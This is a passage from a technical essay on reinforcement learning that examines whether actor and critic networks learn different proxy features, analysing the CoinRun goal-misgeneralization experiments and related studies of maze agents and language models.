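The variance explains why this result differs from Puli and colleagues'. When examples in a cluster are scattered, a linear model can't give them all the same output, so it reduces the average error by fitting mainly the most common pattern. The size of the cluster barely matters when the model can satisfy the equations almost exactly. Lim and colleagues also proved that a very strong penalty on the outputs makes the logistic solution approach the squared-error one, including its use of shortcuts. A critic's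 equations therefore rule out a proxy only to the extent that the critic can satisfy them.

*Regression as Classification* (Stewart, Bach and colleagues, 2022) compares the features that optimal networks need under each loss, using simplified versions of the training problems. When a network has a single input number and one hidden layer of ReLU units, its output consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each hidden unit adds a kink. For regression, an optimal network needs kinks only at the two ends of the data and where the slope between neighboring points changes, while for classification it needs them only at the ends and where the label changes.

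In the corridor, the slope of *V* rises from 0.729 between the first two cells to 1 between the last two, so the regression solution can have kinks at all five cells. The best action never changes, so the classification solution needs no kinks between the end cells. The theorem covers only one-dimensional data, but it confirms that the two losses can lead to different hidden features even when the networks have the same design and inputs.

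### Critics trained by classification

Some recent critics are trained with cross-entropy, which might seem to make them more like actors. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of possible returns into bins and trains the critic to output a probability for each. The predicted return is the probability-weighted average of the bin values. For example, a return of 8.1 can be represented as a probability of 0.9 on a bin at 8 and 0.1 on a bin at 9. The paper's best method spreads the probability over about six neighboring bins.

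These critics outperformed ones trained with squared error, by about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network and by 67% in peak performance on a simulated robot task. Keeping the bins but training with squared error gave no improvement, so the gain came from the loss function. Their performance also fell more slowly when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

The critic still has to get the size of the return right, though. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the target, so it can't keep reducing the loss just by becoming more confident that one return is higher than another. The important difference for proxies is whether the target specifies a size or only an order, and cross-entropy works with both. Farebrother and colleagues measured their agents' performance, not which features the critics used, so their results don't show whether these critics are more prone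 to shortcuts.

### Critics that learn from their own predictions

Simplicity bias might also affect the actor and critic differently because of how the critic gets its targets. A critic can learn from complete returns or from bootstrapped targets, which combine the next reward with the critic's own prediction for the next state. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) analyzed both kinds of target for a critic that stores a separate value for each state.

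They split the value function into components, each with a number μ. A component with μ = 1 is the same in every state, while one with μ = −1 changes sign, on average, at every step. With complete returns, the error in every component shrinks at the same rate. With one-step bootstrapped targets, it shrinks as

$$e^{-(1-\gamma\mu)t}$$

so the critic learns components that change abruptly much sooner than smooth ones. Many PPO programs use a mixture controlled by λ, for which the same reasoning gives a rate of (1 − γμ)/(1 − γλμ). At γ = 0.999, the setting in the Ninja example, the rates are:

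| Critic's target | Smoothest component (μ = 1) | Most abrupt component (μ = −1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete returns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture with λ = 0.95 | 0.020 | 1.026 | 52 |
| One-step bootstrapping | 0.001 | 1.999 | 1,999 |

The distance to a coin changes gradually as the agent walks, so a bootstrapping critic may learn sudden changes in value before it learns how this distance affects value. A neural network's bias toward smooth functions works against this, a tension that Lyle and colleagues describe.

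In their experiments, networks trained on bootstrapped targets in tasks with frequent rewards behaved somewhat like lookup tables, in that an update for one state had little effect on others. Networks trained with policy gradients, the family of methods used to train PPO's actor, generalized more between states. This difference weakens the assumption that both networks will learn the same simple feature, since the critic may learn features in a different order. But it doesn't make the critic more likely to track the intended goal, because a critic that behaves like a lookup table may have just memorized its training states.

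### When the asymmetry matters

The effect of simplicity bias depends on what the cheapest feature predicts:

| The cheapest useful feature predicts | Actor | Critic of *V* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action and the return | Can stop there | Can stop there | Distance to the wall |
| The best action only | Can stop there | Needs more | Painted arrow |
| The return only | Needs more | Can stop there | Number of parts left on the assembly line |

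The asymmetry in the original argument appears only in the second row, where a simple feature predicts the order of the actions but not the size of the returns. Even there, it appears only if the critic has enough training and capacity to remove the error that the simple feature leaves. The extra feature the critic learns must also separate the intended goal from the proxy, which the distance to the wall doesn't do.

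In the first row, the objection succeeds because a strong bias leads both networks to the same proxy, even though the actor's criterion is looser. In the second row, the bias strengthens the case for an asymmetry. An actor with no preference for simple features might use both the arrow and the coin, but one with a strong preference will use only the arrow, while the remaining prediction error still pushes the critic to learn the distance to the coin. "Go right" is an extreme case, because it is simpler than any accurate estimate of the return.

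Simplicity bias also gives premise 4 the support it lacked, by explaining why training would find the simpler solutions among those open to the actor. In a related explanation, the 2022 blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that reaching the end of a level is a simpler goal than collecting a coin there, takes fewer parameters to specify, and so occupies a larger region of the space of possible networks. Its two authors call this a guess and had run no experiments. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the size of these regions. The linear example with sign and size supports the commenter, because the actor's weights there depend on the direction of the early updates and on how soon they fade.

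A goal can also be simple to describe but hard for a network to learn. The end of a level may be a plain wall that is hard to tell from other walls, while a coin is small but brightly colored. Hermann and Lampinen suggest checking which features are easy to recover from an untrained network, as a quick way to predict which ones training will favor. For an agent that sees only pixels, that test could rank the arrow, the wall and the coin by how easy they are to recover before training starts.

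## Does the argument explain the CoinRun agent?

The corridor with a coin in cell 6 and a wall behind it is a simplified version of CoinRun, the game in which an actor and its critic learned different proxies. The CoinRun experiment is a useful test of the argument because a single training run produced both the actor and the critic, and the researchers examined each separately.

### The moved coin

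Koch, Langosco and colleagues published the first version of the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their 2022 revision, the paper on goal misgeneralization discussed earlier, added the main tests of the critic.

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, beside the end wall. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The network receives one screen at a time and has no memory. Koch and colleagues trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn general skills rather than memorize a few routes.

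They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent kept dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin by accident. Such accidents are common; in a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. When it missed the coin, it kept jumping at the end wall, with the coin somewhere to its left.

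Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The more often the coin was placed at random in training, the less often the agent ignored it in the test. Two of the researchers described the work in a blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). One commenter there read the graph as showing that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third, though agents died or got stuck more often.

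That is a large effect for so few levels. An agent that always ignores the coin loses at most 2% of its possible training return, so it would meet a tolerance of 0.02 in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem. PPO evidently kept improving the policy after it met that tolerance.

Shah and colleagues replicated the failure and found that they could also prevent it by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent then learned to collect coins anywhere in a level, so the network can learn to find the coin when training favors doing so. Once some training coins are placed before the end wall, "move right" no longer ranks the actions correctly in every training state.

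### What the critic responds to

To find out what the critic had learned, Koch and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

A critic predicts the return of the actor it was trained with. This actor doesn't seek coins, but it often runs into the coin anyway, so an accurate critic would have to respond to whether the coin is still ahead. If the actor gets the coin in 59% of levels, the expected return at the start of a level is a little under 5.9, and it falls to 0 once the agent has passed the coin for good.

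Koch and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs of these changes were hard to interpret because buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards, sometimes seemed to raise the predicted value. The researchers therefore used only the size of each change, and they allowed that the coin might still matter somewhat. The blog post's plot of the critic's output over one episode similarly shows a possible response to the coin and a far stronger one as the agent approached the wall. There is good evidence that the wall matters more than the coin, but weaker evidence that the coin doesn't matter at all.

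### Through the wall

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco concluded that the actor and the critic had both learned to favor a proxy over the coin. They did not yet have evidence that the actor's proxy differed from the critic's. The revised paper added a test that could reveal a difference by letting the agent walk through the end wall.

All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and was lower on the far side. Koch and colleagues concluded that the actor's proxy was "move right" and the critic's was "move to the wall", and that the actor and critic have different inductive biases.

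With a solid wall, several quite different rules lead to the same behavior:

| What the actor might have learned | Solid wall, coin moved | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Go to where the coin used to be | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Go to the end wall | Runs to the end | Stops there or turns back |
| Go right whenever the wall is in view | Runs to the end | Goes through |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Goes through |

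The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location. The agent's behavior at the permeable wall is evidence against that description, because an agent with that goal would have stopped.

The test doesn't separate the last two rows as clearly. In training, going right was always correct when a wall was on the screen, so the actor may have learned to use the wall as a cue to go right. The agent would then go through the wall and continue right for at least as long as the wall stayed in view. The 114 crossings rule out the wall as the actor's destination, but the actor might still use it as a cue.

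A later replication gives some reason to think the actor does respond to the wall. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a PPO agent ask for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. Over 1,000 test levels, it asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the misplaced coin. If the actor had learned only "move right", its action probabilities should be no more uncertain at the wall than anywhere else. One interpretation Trinh and colleagues offer is that the agent realizes the coin is missing. A simpler one is that the situation is unfamiliar, because in training the agent reached the coin before spending any time against the wall.

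### What the argument explains

The coin is to the right in every training level, so the rule "move right, and jump when something is in the way" ranks the actions correctly almost everywhere. This is the corridor's constant rule with obstacle avoidance added. The actor has to detect enemies, gaps and ledges, but it doesn't need to detect the coin or the wall. Koch and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the policy is simple in terms of actions.

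The critic can't use the rule "move right" because it receives a state and outputs one number, not an action. Its prediction has to depend on something on the screen that varies with the expected return, such as closeness to the wall.

Discounting is probably not the main reason, because at the γ of 0.999 used here, a coin 35 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999³⁵ = 9.66, only about 3% less than a coin within reach. The risk of dying could easily matter more. If the agent dies in one level out of ten, for example, the start of a level is worth about 8.7 and the last step almost 10. A critic that tracks the wall would then mostly be tracking how much danger is left.

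The argument explains the difference between the two proxies well. A simple rule gives the best action but not the return, and in that case the two losses should lead to different features.

The argument doesn't explain why the critic also ended up with a proxy. The conjecture was that having to predict magnitudes would make the critic less likely to rely on one. In CoinRun, predicting magnitudes made the critic depend on the scene, but on the wall rather than the coin. As in the corridor, the coin and the wall are always together in training, so the critic's loss is the same whichever one it relies on.

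Something else must have determined which one the agent learned, and size is a plausible candidate. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the rest of the scene, which they use to explain why a program for detecting unusual images rarely flagged those in which the coin had moved. A wall is much larger, so a network may learn to recognize it sooner. But nobody has tested this, for example by enlarging the coin.

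CoinRun also can't be evidence that actors are *more likely* than critics to rely on proxies, because both did here. The actor's rule may be cruder than the critic's, but both gave the wrong answer when the coin moved.

### One network with two heads

According to the appendix to the revised paper, the actor and critic were feedforward networks on top of a shared stack of convolutional layers, which process images. A comment on *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, an Alignment Forum post, describes the usual form of this design, called Impala. Three convolutional blocks lead to one fully connected layer, whose output goes to both a linear policy head and a linear value head.

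So the two proxies didn't come from separate ways of processing the image. The actor had access to whatever the critic used to detect the wall, but still didn't treat the wall as a destination. This counts against the strong form of the shared-layers objection, which holds that an actor that shares features with its critic will pursue the same thing. A weaker form survives, because the actor could use the critic's wall feature as a cue for moving right. An actor that reads a distance without a direction would do this, as in the corridor.

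"Different inductive biases" is also a rather imprecise explanation, because the actor and the critic processed the same screens through the same layers. They differed in their heads and their losses, and the experiment doesn't distinguish a built-in preference for certain features from a difference in what the two losses require. The argument about ranking and prediction depends only on the second.

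Trinh and colleagues' work suggests that the shared layers may hardly represent the coin, which would also help explain why the critic didn't respond to it. They trained a second program to decide, at each step, whether their misgeneralizing agent should act or hand over to an expert agent. This program trained directly on levels with moved coins, so its training strongly favored learning where the coin was. One version received the screen as input, and the other received only the output of the misgeneralizing agent's second-to-last layer.

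| What the program saw | Asked for help, coin present | Asked for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The version that received the screen as input asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The version that received the agent's features asked near ledges instead, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't capture the coin's existence. If they are right and the critic uses the same layer, no value head could respond to the coin, however strict its loss.

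This evidence is indirect. Many of the moved coins were on ledges, so the program had a good substitute for the coin and may not have needed the information in the features. Trying to read the coin's position directly from the layer would be a more convincing test.

Some evidence also points the other way. jbkjr and Langosco examined a CoinRun network published by another group, in which one feature appeared to detect coins in ordinary levels. In levels with moved coins, several features responded to images containing coins, but those images often also contained buzzsaws or colored ground. The network may have recognized the coin mainly in its usual surroundings. If so, both the actor and the critic could have had a coin feature during training that stopped working properly when the coin was moved.

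### Estimates for places the agent never visited

The mismatch at the permeable wall could also have arisen because both networks were extrapolating. In training, an episode ended when the agent took the coin, so the agent never stood beyond the wall and neither loss constrained the networks' outputs there. A low estimate on the far side could reflect a learned link between the wall and high returns, or it could be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar image.

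The low estimate after the wall was closer to the truth than the high one before it, because an agent that has missed the coin, gone through the wall and kept going right will earn nothing. The critic's mistake was to predict a large return just before the wall, where its estimate peaked. These estimates are forecasts, so the drop after the wall doesn't imply that the agent should go back. Koch and colleagues add an interpretation when they treat the highest forecast as the critic's goal.

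Critics in other algorithms can also be unreliable outside their data while the actor behaves well. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a critic that learned *Q* overestimated the values of actions it had rarely seen, but the policy still learned the correct behavior because it almost never sampled those actions. The comparison with the CoinRun agent is loose, since the critic in that paper takes actions as inputs and its errors were overestimates.

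Extrapolation is a weaker explanation for the 950 images. They differed from familiar images mainly in whether a coin was visible, and the critic's output consistently followed the stage of the level. Arbitrary responses to unfamiliar images wouldn't be so regular.

### An actor that doesn't follow its critic

A PPO agent doesn't use its value estimates to choose actions, as jbkjr and Langosco mention in their post, so its policy can pick actions that lead to lower estimates. Koch and colleagues reason that an actor consistent with its critic should stay at the wall or return to it after passing through. That would be true of an agent that moved toward states with high estimated values.

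PPO does connect the two functions, but only through the advantages, and only in states that come up in training. Suppose the critic outputs 9.9 at the wall and 7 just beyond it. If training continued in levels with permeable walls, the one-step surprise for going through would be

$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 7 - 9.9 = -2.9$$

With λ at 0.95, this surprise would be a large part of the estimated advantage, so the first updates would tend to make the agent less likely to go through the wall. This would start to bring the actor in line with the critic. Training makes the two consistent in the states the agent visits, and this agent had never encountered a permeable wall.

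This account explains why the actor and critic disagree there without assuming a special bias. Training held them to different criteria on the same states and did not require them to match on any others. The account also supports the revised paper's warning that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function. Even a correct critic can correct the actor only during training, when there was nothing wrong with moving right.

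### Two versions of the game

Jacob Hilton, whose team had published the network and interpretability tools that jbkjr and Langosco used, raised a more technical objection in the comments on the 2021 post. He pointed out that CoinRun has two slightly different versions. The network was trained on the original, but the levels with moved coins were based on the Procgen version, which lacks some gray squares in the top-left corner of the screen. The test images therefore differed from the training images more than the researchers had realized.

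In the post, the published network's critic appeared to attribute value to the coin in ordinary levels but generally not in the modified ones. Part of that change could come from the graphics rather than the coin's position. Hilton also suggested checking whether the coin feature had become less active or counted for less in the value estimate. The first would point to the shared layers, and the second to the layers that turn their features into a value.

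The mismatch doesn't undermine the main result. The published network also ran past moved coins, and Hilton had no doubt that the CoinRun agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. Koch and colleagues trained their own agents on Procgen levels, so the objection doesn't obviously apply to the later tests with 950 images and the permeable wall.

### Later work on what agents pursue

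Researchers have reproduced the actor's behavior in CoinRun several times, but apparently nobody has repeated the tests of the critic, so the evidence that the actor and critic learned different proxies still comes from the original group. That group's 114 crossings are repeated episodes rather than separately trained agents, so they give little idea of how often another training run would produce the same pair of proxies.

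The proxy an agent learns can depend on the random seed. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow gem in a maze and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, which looked like a preference for color over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) retrained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents had learned to detect the object through one color channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and a new seed could change the preference. A critic's choice between a wall and a coin might be less arbitrary because the two differ so much in size, but testing that would take more than one agent.

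Other agents' preferences have been more systematic. Brown and Young studied maze agents whose actor and critic shared layers. For each agent, they fitted a score to each object, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices between pairs of objects left out of the fitting. The predictions were right for about 90% of pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than color, and goals from an early stage of training often persisted after a later stage rewarded something else. If CoinRun agents are similar, an actor that learns "move right" early could keep that habit even after its critic has learned to use more of the scene.

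An actor can also represent the intended goal and still pursue something else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco's group had trained to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner. The network contained several redundant representations of its goals. A few features of each maze were enough to predict whether the network would misgeneralize, which suggests that it pursued different goals in different mazes. In Trinh and colleagues' account of CoinRun, by contrast, the learned features hardly represent the coin.

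An agent can keep following a fixed order of actions, just as it can keep moving in one direction. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent for Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key to unlock the way to a gem. With every barrier removed, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time.

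The closest recent parallel to the split between actor and critic comes from language models. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate a 5-by-5 grid and shop on a simulated website. They trained linear readouts to predict the relative value of the available actions from the models' internal states. In the grid, the readout identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the readout missed it in at most 1.8% of states. For pairs of products on the website, the corresponding figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%, respectively.

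These models had no critic. The researchers supplied the values that the readouts learned to predict, so the results don't show which features a critic would have found during training. They do show that a network can contain the information needed to rank actions correctly without acting on it. Changing the models' internal states along the readout's direction also had only limited and inconsistent effects on their choices. Apparently, the features that a readout can use to predict the value are not always the ones that drive the action. The same would be true of a CoinRun network if its policy head and value head relied on different features.
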